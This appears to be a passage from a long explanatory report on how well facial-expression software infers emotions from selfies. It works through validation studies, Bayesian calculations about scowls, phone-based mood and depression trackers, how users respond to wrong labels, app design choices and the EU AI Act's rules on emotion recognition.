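Few researchers have compared the software's output directly with self-reports. In the video-call experiment mentioned earlier (*Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*), 104 people talked in pairs about recent experiences that had made them angry, happy or sad, for up to two minutes each. After each story, they rated their emotions from 1 to 6. A commercial program called FACET analyzed 30 frames per second.

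FACET's score for anger is defined as the logarithm of the odds that an expert coder would see an angry expression in the frame, so it does not measure anger itself. The researchers converted the scores to probabilities and counted an expression as present if the probability reached 80%. The table shows the averages for the speakers.

| Topic of the story | Reported anger | Frames with "anger" | Reported sadness | Frames with "sadness" | Reported joy | Frames with "joy" |
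|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something that made them angry | 2.5 | 0.7% | 1.7 | 0.4% | 2.6 | 63% |
| Something that made them happy | 1.1 | 0.6% | 1.2 | 0.3% | 4.3 | 64% |
| Something that made them sad | 1.5 | 1.3% | 3.1 | 0.4% | 2.0 | 51% |

Neither the software's sadness readings nor its anger readings differed significantly between the stories. An app that labeled each angry story as happy, sad or angry, based on which label appeared most often, would have called most of the speakers happy.

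Speakers reported about as much joy as anger while telling the angry stories, so the software was partly right to label their faces "joy". But they reported much more joy during the happy stories, and the share of frames labeled "joy" hardly changed. The listeners' faces were more informative. The software labeled 68% of their frames "joy" during happy stories, 56% during angry ones and 35% during sad ones, the same order as the listeners' own ratings of joy.

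The experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so the software may have picked up small differences in anger or sadness that the researchers missed. The 80% threshold would also exclude faint expressions, and any app that used such a threshold would miss them too.

Azevedo, Bouchet and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, report a higher rate of agreement. MetaTutor is a program that teaches college students about the human circulatory system. Five times during a session, students rated how strongly they felt 19 emotions "right now". The researchers compared these ratings with the output of FaceReader 5, an older version of a commercial classifier, for the preceding ten seconds. After the researchers grouped similar emotions, such as anger and frustration, the ratings and the classifier's output agreed 75.6% of the time. Agreement was 84% for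 happiness but only 7% for surprise.

The overall figure is hard to interpret because FaceReader classified most students as neutral at each of the five points. If 80 of 100 students feel neutral and a program calls everyone neutral, it will agree with 80% of them without detecting any emotion. Grouping emotions also makes agreement more likely. The higher figure for happiness doesn't mean that FaceReader could track how students' enjoyment changed. As the session went on, students reported less positive emotion and more of some negative emotions, such as frustration. According to FaceReader, they stayed mostly neutral, with brief changes, usually toward happiness.

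Azevedo and colleagues consider the two measures complementary and note that the self-reports covered more emotions and more degrees of intensity. Agreement was more than 10% higher when students gave an emotion the top rating than when they gave it a middle rating. This supports the idea that weak feelings explain some of the mismatches. But students mostly had mild feelings while studying, as people do for much of an ordinary day.

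The most encouraging evidence for the software comes from *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, in which a classifier and ten human judges sorted videos of faces into five categories: fear, sexual desire, disgust, amusement and neutral. The judges were right for 19% of the fear videos and 17% of the sexual desire videos, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier beat chance on both, so software can find information in a face that people overlook. On the other three categories, the classifier performed much like the judges, who were right for 44% of the neutral and disgust videos and 33% of the amusement videos. Even where both did better than guessing, they were wrong more than half the time. Both also had videos, which contain more information than a selfie.

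### Would better models or more data close the gap?

Training on more data improves how well networks predict annotators' labels. Gaya-Morey and colleagues tested how well networks trained on one collection did on all the others. Those trained on AffectNet, the largest collection, had the highest average F1 score, at 0.61, while those trained on the best of the posed collections averaged 0.46. On two smaller collections, the AffectNet networks even beat networks trained on those collections. But networks trained on other collections did especially badly on the four collections of spontaneous expressions.

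Predicting what people feel is a different task from predicting annotators' labels, and more of those labels won't necessarily help. Suppose 100 users send in similar smiles. Sixty of them are happy and forty are being polite, but annotators label all 100 happy. A classifier trained on these labels can score 100% on a benchmark that uses them, yet be right about how only 60 of the users feel. Adding a million more smiles labeled the same way wouldn't change that.

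The developer could instead ask users what they felt when they took the picture and train the classifier on their answers. The classifier could then learn to report a 60% chance of happiness, which would better reflect the uncertainty. But if it had to give one label, it would still be right about only 60 of the 100 users, however good it was, unless the camera recorded some difference between the happy smiles and the polite ones.

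Nobody has established how high this ceiling is. The result for fear and sexual desire suggests that it is above human viewers' accuracy, at least for video. Other findings suggest that it is well below perfect accuracy for a still. In the laboratory, people often felt emotions other than amusement without making the expected movements, and posed and spontaneous smiles differ partly in speed, which a photograph doesn't record. To estimate the ceiling for selfies, researchers could collect pictures with self-reports from the same moment and see where a classifier's accuracy stops rising as they add more data. Errors in the self-reports would make the estimate somewhat too low.

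Jamróz and colleagues recommend combining the face with the voice, and a developer could also add information about the situation. These additions might well improve predictions of feelings, but the improvement wouldn't show that the face alone had become easier to read.

Developers could also close the gap by claiming less. Khan and Stinson want them to follow Fridlund's theory and present the software as detecting expressions that people make on purpose. Northeastern Global News reports that in 2020 a Canon subsidiary fitted its Beijing office with doors that opened when someone smiled. Such a door only has to detect the smile, so it works even if the employee is unhappy.

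Some scientists hoped that machine learning would also settle which emotions exist and whether each has its own expression. In the same article, Lisa Feldman Barrett explains why it hasn't. Most classifiers use supervised learning, in which people choose the categories before training begins. POSTER++ can reach 92% on RAF-DB because annotators applied seven labels consistently, and it would have learned any other seven labels applied as consistently. *Labels and Emotions Machine Learning's Scientific Objects* argues that the psychology of facial expression suited machine learning so well because both relied on facial images and emotion labels. That made the theory convenient for engineers, but it doesn't show that the theory is true.

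In unsupervised learning, an algorithm groups data without labels. If emotions fell naturally into the familiar categories, we might expect its groups to resemble them. When researchers applied both methods to three existing sets of emotion data, the results didn't match. Le Mau and colleagues' computer-made groups of actors' portraits, described earlier, seldom resembled the standard categories either. But these results aren't conclusive evidence against the categories, because an unsupervised algorithm groups data by whatever varies most. In photographs of faces, that could be age, lighting or head shape, and the algorithm could easily miss a real but subtle difference between anger and fear.

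## How much one image should change an estimate of what someone feels

A scowl in the morning selfie should make anger seem more likely than it did before. How much more likely depends on how often the user is angry, how often they scowl when angry, and how often they scowl when they aren't. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, combines these numbers:

p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) / [p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) + p(scowl | no anger) × p(no anger)]

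### One scowl, step by step

The terms have the following meanings:

- p(anger) is the base rate, the chance that the user is angry before anyone looks at the picture. Assume that it is 5%, so p(no anger) is 95%.
- p(scowl | anger) is the reliability of the scowl. The average of 23% that Durán and Fernández-Dols found for full or partial configurations can stand in for it.
- p(scowl | no anger) is the false-positive rate, the chance of a scowl when the user isn't angry. Assume 5% here too.
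- p(anger | scowl) is the result, the chance that a scowling user is angry.

In a set of 10,000 selfies, the user would be angry in 500 and would scowl in 115 of those (23%). The user would also scowl in 475 (5%) of the other 9,500. The user would therefore be angry in 115 of the 590 selfies with a scowl, or about 19%. The scowl almost quadruples the chance of anger, from 5% to 19%, but the user probably still isn't angry.

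A face without a scowl changes the estimate much less. Of the 9,410 selfies without a scowl, 385 are of angry users, so the chance of anger falls only from 5% to 4%. An app that reported "not angry" for each of these faces would be right 96% of the time, compared with 95% if it reported "not angry" for every user without looking at any faces.

The 23% is an average across six emotions, and the figure for anger may differ. Barrett estimated the figure for anger at about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. But in the experiment with second graders who lost to a cheater, only 4% made the expected face. If that were the usual rate, a scowl would not be evidence of anger, because people would scowl about as often when they weren't angry.

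### How often people scowl without being angry

The false-positive rate matters even more. If people scowl in 2% of the moments when they aren't angry, a scowl raises the chance of anger to 38%, but if they scowl in 10% of those moments, it raises the chance to only 11%. Most production studies didn't report this rate, so nobody knows which figure is closer.

People may lower their brows fairly often when they aren't angry. *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections* lists concentration, confusion, skepticism, pain, physical effort and triumph among the states in which people do so. In *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions*, McDuff, Kodra and colleagues (2017) recorded 1,862 people through their own webcams as they watched advertisements for products such as chocolate and pet food. Software detected lowered brows in 20.7% of the recordings.

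That figure can't be used as a false-positive rate for selfies, because the advertisements lasted 27 seconds on average and a photograph taken at a random moment would catch far fewer lowered brows. Also, nobody asked the viewers whether the advertisements annoyed them. A lowered brow is only part of a scowl, but the 23% includes partial scowls, so a matching false-positive rate has to include them too.

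Concentration could produce many of the false positives because it is much more common than anger. In *Tracking everyday emotional experiences in university students with the distinct mood assessment*, students reported being concentrated in 12.3% of their entries and angry in 1.2%. If angry students scowled 23% of the time, concentrating students would need to scowl only about 2% of the time to produce as many scowls.

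### How often people are angry

The students' 1.2% is well below the 5% assumed above, but in *The Role of Co-occurring Emotions and Personality Traits in Anger Expression*, people reported anger on 6.19% of occasions over two weeks. That study counted anger of any strength, and 475 of its 660 reports were of slight anger. The students selected the emotions that applied to them, and may not have bothered to select a faint one. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as "angry" before looking for a base rate.

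The table shows the chance that a scowling person is angry for three base rates of anger, keeping the reliability at 23%. The 40% base rate is an invented figure for someone who has just had a quarrel.

| Base rate of anger | 2% false positives | 5% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 38% | 19% | 11% |
| 40% | 88% | 75% | 61% |

The same scowl can leave anger very unlikely or make it very likely, depending on numbers that don't appear in the picture.

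Happiness is much more common. People in the two-week study reported feeling at least some on 68% of occasions, so detecting it with 70% accuracy would be little better than always answering "happy".

### When software looks for the scowl

These calculations assume that every scowl is identified correctly. Suppose instead that a classifier detects 80% of scowls and wrongly reports one in 5% of other faces. It would be right about 94% of the 10,000 selfies, but half of the roughly 940 scowls it reported would be on faces that weren't scowling, because faces without a scowl are much more common. About 110 of the reported scowls would come from angry users, so a reported scowl would mean a 12% chance of anger.

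The assumed error rates aren't especially high. McDuff and colleagues tested their software on webcam videos, and it agreed with human coders about lowered brows in what works out to roughly 91% of frames. Newer software may do better, but even perfect detection would only bring the chance of anger back up to 19%.

### Why a finding about groups may say little about one person

Researchers often report the correlation between expression and feeling rather than how often people scowl. The average correlation in the meta-analysis was .30, which means the two share 9% of their variance, so an estimate of what any one person feels could still be far off.

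If people rated their anger from 0 to 10 and their ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, guessing the average for everyone would put 95% of guesses within about 3.9 points of the true rating. Adjusting each guess for the intensity of the person's scowl would narrow that margin only slightly, to about 3.7 points.

The same correlation is easy to detect in a group. If researchers divided 200 such people into those who scowled more and those who scowled less, average anger would differ by about one point, more than three times the difference that chance would typically produce. But about 40% of the people who scowled more would be less angry than average.

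In McDuff and colleagues' data, for example, women smiled in 26.0% of recordings and men in 19.7%, a difference far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. Yet someone who knew only that a viewer had smiled and guessed that the viewer was a woman would be right just 57% of the time if men and women were equally common.

News reports can easily turn group findings into claims about individuals. In December 2026, Prada wrote in Vice that AI might recognize an unhappy marriage "just by looking at your face" (*Researchers Use AI Facial Tracking To Spot Unhappy Marriages*, 2026). StudyFinds was more careful, noting that the researchers regarded their work as an early test (*AI Facial Tracking Could Help Spot Troubled Marriages, Study Finds*, 2026). Both articles describe research by Fora, Miville and colleagues (*Characterizing multidimensional facial synchrony for relationship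 quality detection*, 2026).

Fora and colleagues used videos of married couples in conversation. Only 27 of about 150 couples had enough usable footage of both faces, and the researchers analyzed one minute from each. Software measured 20 facial movements 25 times a second. For each movement, they multiplied the two partners' readings at each moment and added the results over periods of up to 40 seconds. An algorithm then sorted the couples into two groups without information about their marriages.

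The facial method scored .80 and a simpler statistical method .46. These scores measure how compact and far apart the two groups are, on a scale from −1 to 1. They aren't accuracy rates, and a method can score high even if it puts couples in the wrong group. According to StudyFinds, most of the 14 couples who had rated their marriages lower ended up in the "unhappy" group, but fewer than half of the 13 who had rated theirs higher ended up in the other. At least a third of the couples in the "unhappy" group had therefore given their marriages a higher rating.

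"Unhappy" is also a strong word for some of the other couples. Fora and colleagues set the cutoff at a combined score of 80 out of 90, so a couple with 78 counted as distressed, although its partners averaged 39 out of 45 and clinicians have used a cutoff of 29 for individuals. They chose 80 partly because of how the couples had already separated on their map, which probably makes the match between faces and marriages look better than it would in a new sample. Because they multiplied the raw readings, two people who both smiled throughout would also get a high "synchrony" score even if their smiles didn't rise and fall together.

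*The dance of smiles (2024)* offers better evidence of a difference between groups. It compared 31 couples seeking treatment with 30 who weren't distressed, and found that partners in the non-distressed couples smiled in step with each other more. This finding may help psychologists understand relationships, but it wouldn't justify telling a particular couple that their marriage is in trouble.

### From lowered brows to lasting conditions

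Some conclusions from a selfie need much less support than others. Here they are in order, from the least demanding to the most:

1. **The brows are lowered.** A trained coder can check this in the picture. One clear image may be enough, although a neutral picture of the same person would help if their brows are naturally low.
2. **Other people would call the face angry.** A developer has to ask viewers, and the answer may change with their culture and the wording of the question. But the viewers see the same image as the software, so one image can be enough here too.
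3. **The person feels bad.** This needs evidence about feelings, which usually means self-reports. McDuff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the odds that a state was pleasant were 4.84 times as high with raised lip corners as without, and about half as high with lowered brows as without. If a face without a smile had an even chance of going with a pleasant feeling, one with a smile would have an 83% chance.
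4. **The person feels angry.** Researchers also have to rule out sadness, fear, pain, concentration and anything else that lowers the brows. They would need to know how often people scowl in each of these states, and how common each one is.
5. **The person has a lasting condition, such as depression or dementia.** A bad morning can look the same in a photograph as a bad year. This conclusion needs observations on several occasions, or in a carefully standardized situation, and a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the face.

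Even the third conclusion is less simple than it looks, because people often feel good and bad at once. In *Emotions in Everyday Life*, participants reported positive and negative emotions together 33% of the time. People in the two-week study reported some happiness in 46% of their angry moments. Labeling those moments "negative", "happy" or "angry" would be only partly right.

Research on lasting conditions has had some success in telling groups apart. *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment* (Clifford, 2022) used software to analyze the faces of 493 people during a memory test. Those with cognitive impairment showed fewer positive and more negative expressions, which helped distinguish them from people without impairment. But the method couldn't reliably identify the cause of the impairment. Everyone also took the same test, whereas people take selfies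 in all kinds of situations.

### What more information could add

More pictures help less than one might expect. If two scowling selfies were independent evidence, they would raise the chance of anger from 5% to 53%. But two pictures taken a second apart aren't independent, because someone squinting at the sun in one will be squinting in the other. A second picture like this can correct some of the software's mistakes, but not the mistake of taking a squint for anger. Pictures from different days are more independent, but the user may feel different each day.

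Repeated observations are more useful for measuring something that lasts. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint a subtle sign of relationship quality* reports that stable differences between couples accounted for about 45% of the variance in smile synchrony. Averaging four conversations would raise that share to about 77%, by the usual formula for repeated measurements. The average would describe the couple more consistently, but it still might not show how happy they were.

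A personal baseline could improve the estimate considerably. If one user scowls in 2% of the moments when they aren't angry and another in 15%, and the other numbers stay the same, a scowl would mean a 38% chance of anger in the first user and 7% in the second. The higher within-person correlations in laboratory research on humor support the general idea.

Learning a user's baseline takes time, however. A neutral photograph shows the user's face at rest, but the app would need self-reports to learn how often they scowl when they aren't angry. People in the two-week study reported anger only about six times each on average, and if people scowl in 23% of angry moments, only one or two of those six would include a scowl. An app would need many months of pictures and self-reports to learn what one user's angry face looks like.

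Video can remove some false positives by showing that a movement is part of speaking or that a brow never moves. If video halved the false-positive rate from 5% to 2.5%, which is only a guess, the chance that a scowling person is angry would rise from 19% to 33%. Still, viewers of silent video in the Dutch and Chinese study identified fewer than one in five of the spontaneous emotions.

The evidence that voice helps people judge feelings is promising but indirect. The young adults judged fairly well how good or bad people in videos felt, but they could hear the words as well as the tone, so their success doesn't show how much the voice itself contributed.

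Knowing the situation may add the most. Barrett and colleagues say the relevant circumstances include who else is present, what happened a moment ago, and how hungry or tired the person is. In the quarrel example, the news alone raises the chance of anger from 5% to 40%, more than a scowl alone does, and the two together raise it to 75%.

Context can also make a face less informative. If nearly everyone smiles at a wedding, a smile there is little help in telling who is happy.

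A selfie rarely shows that the person in it has just quarrelled with someone. The app would probably have to ask them whether they had, and it could just as easily ask whether they are angry.

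## Evidence from mood trackers and reflection tools

Developers have added face analysis to selfie journals, companion robots and video calls, and researchers have used phone cameras to look for signs of low mood and depression. The value of such a tool depends partly on how often its readings match what users say they feel, and partly on what users do with a wrong reading. A wrong reading does little harm if the user dismisses it, and it may still prompt them to think about their mood, but a user who believes it ends up with a false idea of how they feel.

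### What the tools claim

The maker of the selfie journal aiMood promises to decode users' emotions. Developers of research prototypes tend to claim less, and they publish more detailed tests.

*MindMirror* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a program for people who spend long days at a computer. The program takes one frame from the webcam, gives it one of seven expression labels, and shows the label as a suggestion that the user can confirm or change. The user then answers questions about what is holding them up, how they have tried to solve it and what their next goal is, and a language model turns the answers into three pieces of advice. The classifier matched the existing labels on 94% of 6,767 test images, but that figure doesn't show how often users would need to correct its labels. Six people who gave feedback on the prototype valued being able to change the label.

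Software that classifies facial expressions often disagreed with what people said they felt in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026). Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each talked with a humanoid robot twice while the software classified their faces. It labeled 25 of the 40 conversations "disgust" or "anger", but the participants most often said they had felt happy, calm or attentive. In five of the eight cases where they reported attention, the software's label was "disgust". The researchers think people looked serious because they were concentrating, or because talking to a machine felt unnatural.

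The software matched the self-reports in 5 of 21 cases (23.8%), leaving out feelings it had no label for, such as calmness. Guessing would have matched 16.7%. Participants reported happiness in 14 of the 21 cases, so a program that always answered "happy" would have been right two thirds of the time. A language model that analyzed what the participants said matched 45% of the self-reports, even though it had more labels to choose from. Its typical mistake was to confuse the emotion in a story with the emotion of the person telling it.

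In *FaceValue*, Park, Tang and Chevalier (2026) describe a program that adds hints to the user's own picture in a video meeting, suggesting how their face might look to other people. A smile produces a green outline and a sparkle, and an angry-looking face produces a yellow outline and a comic-book popping vein. They avoid claiming that the program detects feelings, and it displays no emotion words. Thirteen people used it in five meetings each, and eight found its feedback useful. But one participant said it marked them as negative whenever they were thinking, and another couldn't see any pattern in its readings.

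A display can also look more scientific than it is. *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop* (Shen, 2026) describes an art installation that films visitors and shows the word "Happy" beside a percentage. The percentage is the software's confidence that a person is standing there, and Shen added the word. Another caption, "91% happiness", never changes. Shen built the installation to criticize emotion recognition, but someone using a wellness mirror at home could not easily tell whether its percentages meant any more than these.

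### Mood and depression in phone pictures

A tracker that takes many pictures over weeks might do better than one that relies on a single selfie. *MoodCapture* (Nepal, Pillai and colleagues, 2024), the best-known trial of this idea, analyzed data from 177 people with major depressive disorder, recruited across the United States. Three times a day for 90 days, an app asked the participants about their symptoms and took a burst of photographs as they responded to the statement "I have felt down, depressed, or hopeless". They had agreed to be photographed but didn't know exactly when the camera would be active. The study tested whether software could tell from the photographs if a person's answers were above or below a standard cutoff for depression.

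Dartmouth reported an accuracy of 75% in its announcement, *Phone App Uses AI to Detect Depression From Facial Cues* (2024), and said the technology could be publicly available within five years. But about 67% of the photographs were taken when people scored as depressed, so a program that always answered "depressed" would have been about 67% accurate.

Nepal and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for pictures of depressed and non-depressed people. A program that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The table shows the results for several kinds of information.

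| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Age, gender and time spent on the survey | 52% |
| Facial action units | 54% |
| Direction of gaze | 55% |
| Head position | 55% |
| Three-dimensional positions of points on the face | 60% |
| The whole photograph, including the background | 61% |

Facial movements were hardly more useful than the participant's age, gender and survey time. Nepal and colleagues suggest this is because phone pictures often show only part of a face. The positions of points on the face did better, but they depend on the shape of the head and how the person holds the phone as well as on expression. Some of the most informative points were on the outline of the cheek.

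The network that analyzed whole photographs could have used the lighting or the furniture, but if it did, this helped little. Its balanced accuracy was only one percentage point higher than that of the model based on points, and it did worse on another measure of overall agreement. The surroundings may still reveal something about mood. Nepal and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 22 people logged their emotions along with pictures of their everyday lives, and the objects around them were related to the emotions they reported.

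Everyone in the MoodCapture study had a diagnosis of depression, so the results don't show whether the software could tell people with depression from people without it. The researchers did test it on people whose pictures it hadn't been trained on, as would be the case for a new user.

Later projects have changed how and when the phone collects data. *FacePsy* (2024) describes a system that starts recording when people do certain things on their phones, such as opening particular apps, so it doesn't depend on their answering a survey. The system extracts facial measurements on the phone itself. *MoodPupilar* (2024) describes a model that predicts average daily mood from the pupils rather than from facial expressions.

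*MoodCam* (Islam, Zhang and Bae, 2024) used the FacePsy system to predict mood. For four weeks, 25 people rated how pleasant and how activated they felt, up to three times a day. The phone recorded their facial movements, smiles, head position, eye opening and the positions of points on the face, but not the background. For pleasantness, the model had an AUC of .64. This means that, given a random moment of unpleasant mood and a random moment of neutral or pleasant mood, it would correctly pick out the unpleasant one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

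The model predicted the next day's average pleasantness (.61) almost as well as pleasantness in the present moment (.64). This may be partly because moods can last. But the model may also have learned which participants were generally in a better mood, in which case its score would overstate how well it could track changes in one user's mood.

The largest of these studies looks more encouraging at first. Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, collected 405,448 eight-second clips from 233 American adults over a week. The participants had agreed to the recording but didn't know that their smiles would be studied. Smiling was lowest on Monday and highest on Sunday, and the daily averages correlated at .92 with the happiness Americans had reported in a national poll. Smiling also rose and fell over the day much as pleasant feelings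 had in earlier research.

The .92 correlation comes from comparing seven daily averages, and the happiness ratings came from other people. Cinema ticket sales probably peak at the weekend too and might correlate just as well with national happiness, but they wouldn't show whether a particular filmgoer was happy. Poh and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, didn't compare the smiles with the participants' own reports of their mood. Their method could be useful for tracking the average well-being of a population, but it hasn't yet been shown to measure how one person felt on a particular day.

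### Users whose faces move differently

Average results can also hide that a tracker would rarely work for some people. Parkinson's disease often makes the face less mobile (facial masking), so someone with the disease may be amused without visibly smiling. Medication can change how freely they move, and a mood tracker might record this as a change in mood. Facial palsy weakens or paralyzes facial muscles, often on one side. One lip corner may then droop, which looks like part of the sad configuration, and the person's smile may be lopsided, which software could classify as a sneer.

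Autistic people differ widely in how they use their faces, and some make fewer of the expressions that non-autistic people expect. A classifier trained on how other people label faces could miss what an autistic person feels or mistake their neutral face for an unfriendly one. Some people with brain damage can smile on purpose but not spontaneously, so they could look happy in a posed selfie whatever they felt.

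Comparing each picture with the user's neutral face would help with a lip corner that always droops, but not with a muscle that can't move, because there would be no change to detect. Developers would have to test their tools with these users to find out how often the tools fail, and ordinary trials may leave such users out. Dragut and colleagues, for example, accepted only people with no known neurological disorder, which excluded anyone diagnosed with Parkinson's.

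The MoodCapture study provides direct evidence on depression. Facial movements barely distinguished people's worse moments from their better ones. People who are depressed may also find being photographed unpleasant. About 38% of those who answered a question about the automatic photographs found them intrusive or felt uneasy. One wrote, "I am very uncomfortable with my appearance when I'm depressed."

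### Whether people correct a wrong reading

Developers can reply that users know how they feel and will ignore a wrong label. In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis and colleagues (2018) tested how much a device's feedback affects people's judgments of their own emotions. They measured 64 people's skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and showed them the results. They told some participants that the display showed how "alert and engaged" they were, told others that it showed how "stressed" they were, and gave a control group no interpretation.

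These descriptions significantly changed the emotions people said they felt. Participants described ways of testing the system but still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgment because they believed it had special access to their emotions. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected automatic trackers to measure their emotions objectively.

Skin conductance is ambiguous, so a participant who felt keyed up could reasonably have accepted either word. A stricter test is to give people feedback that contains no information. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), people wrote about their experiences while an on-screen "E-meter" appeared to measure their mood but gave random readings. Many users tested it by watching how it reacted to particular words, yet their median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Many made excuses for the meter when it didn't match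 their mood. Some thought that their writing had misrepresented how they felt, or that the meter had detected their real feelings despite what they wrote.

A mood tracker's user could make the same kind of excuse. Someone who feels fine and sees "sad, 82%" might remember a bad night's sleep or an argument last week and decide that the app detected sadness they hadn't noticed. Most people can find some reason to be sad if they look for one, so finding a reason isn't good evidence that the label was right.

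People don't always defer, however. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), users saw an automatic analysis of the emotions in messages they had written, and four said it didn't match what they felt. In *Speejis* (2025), two users of an app that adds emotion symbols to voice messages also disagreed with its readings.

One difference may be how sure people already are of their feelings. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) reports that smartwatch users trusted themselves over the watch when they were certain of how they felt. Even then, data suggesting they were in a worse state sometimes worried them. More positive data made some of them feel better, but a few felt the watch had dismissed their negative emotions. A wrong label can therefore affect people who don't believe it.

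If people who are certain of their feelings are less likely to defer to a tool, then people with alexithymia, who struggle to identify and name their feelings, should be more likely to defer. This is an inference from the smartwatch study, which was small, and direct evidence on alexithymia seems to be lacking. People with alexithymia might also gain the most from a tool that worked.

The nearest evidence comes from *In Sync*, an experiment in which some participants saw their heart rate while they worked on short tasks. The feedback brought their reports of stress closer to their heart rate. Without feedback, people high in neuroticism, a tendency to experience negative emotions, reported more stress than others. With feedback, this difference disappeared. *In Sync* suggests that people who think of themselves as easily stressed may normally report what they expect to feel, and that a measurement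 can correct this. It also offers another explanation for the main result, that participants may simply have used the display to decide what to report.

An app is also harder to test if users adopt some of its wrong labels. Suppose its label matches what users would have said on their own for 40 of 100 selfies. If they see the label first and accept half of the other 60, they will confirm 70 labels, and the developer may conclude that the app is 70% accurate. To avoid this, the app has to ask users how they feel before it shows them the label.

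### Why an inaccurate tool might still help

Supporters of reflection tools can accept most of this and still argue that the label matters less than pausing to reflect. Someone who reads "sad" and thinks "no, I'm just tired" has learned that they are tired. Some FaceValue users described something similar. One noticed that they looked confused when thinking hard, which helped them ask a colleague to explain. Eleven of the 13 users said they preferred the hints to an ordinary picture of themselves or no picture.

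Prompts can make people more aware of their feelings without making them feel better. *Usability, Feasibility, and Effect of a Biocueing Intervention* tested prompts based on bodily signals with young people who had emerging mental health problems. Their emotional awareness increased, but their stress didn't fall significantly, possibly because it was already fairly low.

The argument for the pause has two weaknesses. First, it assumes users will disagree with a wrong label, but the experiments with skin conductance and the random meter show that many won't. Someone who accepts "sad" without much thought has not reflected in any useful way. Second, the pause doesn't require a camera. In *EmoTrack* (2026), users recorded their own mood before and after watching YouTube, and interviews with eight of them suggested that looking back at these records led to some reflection. To justify the camera,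 a developer would need to show that people reflect more, or more accurately, with its reading than with a question alone.

Feedback on a facial expression can also change that expression. One FaceValue user didn't want to look neutral and made a more positive expression when the outline turned yellow. Another relaxed an annoyed-looking face although they weren't angry. Such changes may help in a job interview, where the impression on others matters. In a mood diary, they would make the pictures less informative, because users would learn to produce the face that gets a pleasant label.

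### Four responses to the same selfie

Suppose Mara takes her morning selfie in front of a bright window. She is squinting and her brows are lowered, but she feels fine. A developer could design the app to respond in at least four ways.

The app's message to Mara is "You are sad," which presents a guess as a fact about her. She may reject it, or she may start to wonder what is wrong. She can check it only against her own feelings, which the label has called into question.

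**It says, "Your brows are lowered."** This is true, and she can check it in the picture. She may also notice the window and realize why. But the sentence could worry her if she thinks lowered brows are a bad sign, and she may not know how to respond. Park and colleagues describe an earlier tool that only counted movements such as smiles and nods. It made people more aware of how they came across in meetings, but some did not know what to do about it.

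A mood tracker can ask people how they feel and record their answers, but asking isn't entirely neutral. In *Towards Understanding Emotional Intelligence for Behavior Change Chatbots* (2019), a chatbot that replied with empathy when people reported their mood received a higher percentage of positive reports, although weekly questionnaires showed no significant change in how they felt. One participant became reluctant to report a negative mood because the replies were disheartening.

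The diary suggests "sad" and lets Mara's answer override the label. She changes it to "fine", which makes the entry correct. If she had been less sure, she might have left "sad" in place. Her correction also has to reach every part of the program. In MindMirror, the language model that gives advice receives both the original label and the user's answer, so a rejected label could still influence the advice.

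The table shows the closest test of each design.

| Design | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Announce an emotion | Skin conductance described as stress or engagement (Hollis and colleagues) | The description changed what people said they felt |
| Describe the face | Comic-style hints without emotion words (Park and colleagues) | Most of the 13 users found them useful, but some found them confusing |
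| Ask | Users' own mood records (*EmoTrack*) | Eight interviews suggested some reflection |
| Suggest a label and allow corrections | Editable label from a webcam picture (Luo and colleagues) | Six users valued being able to correct it |

These results can't be used to rank the designs because the studies used different signals and measured different things. Only the first was an experiment comparing groups that received different feedback, and it didn't use faces. A better trial would randomly assign people to the four versions of one selfie app, ask them how they felt before and after each response, and include some labels the researchers knew were wrong.

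Developers might also explain how the app reached its label, for example by telling Mara that it chose "sad" because of her brows. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) studied such explanations for an algorithm that estimated people's moods. Explanations helped users who had no idea how the system worked. Users who already had a theory focused on the system's flaws and lost confidence in it. Some loss of confidence could be an advantage when an app is often wrong about feelings.

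A fifth version would ask Mara how she feels before describing her face. She would have already answered "fine" when she heard about her brows, so the description would be less likely to change her answer, and the developer would get a fair test of the software each time. If she wasn't sure how she felt, she could say so, and the app could leave the entry blank.

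## Laws and company policies on inferring emotion from faces

In the European Union, an app that tells Mara "You are sad" falls under different rules from one that tells her "Your brows are lowered." The rules change again if her employer or school gives her the app. American law is more scattered, and most of it concerns consent, employment or medical claims rather than whether a label matches what someone feels.

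### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one meant for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that biometric data includes facial images, voices, heartbeats and ways of typing, even if the system can't identify the person. The content of written text isn't biometric data, so the definition covers an app that guesses a user's mood from typing rhythm but not one that guesses it from the words of a diary entry.

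The Act has three main rules for these systems, which start at different times.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| No inferring of emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Sellers and users of the systems | February 2, 2025 |
| People must be told that an emotion recognition system is operating | Organizations and professionals that use the systems | August 2, 2026 |
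| Requirements for high-risk systems | Mainly developers | December 2, 2027 |

The high-risk requirements were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. In December 2026, the ban and the duty to inform apply, but the high-risk requirements don't yet.

When those requirements start, developers will have to document how the system works, have it assessed, and use training and test data that meet quality criteria. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but it doesn't specify what an emotion label should be compared with, so a developer might report only how often the software agrees with annotators.

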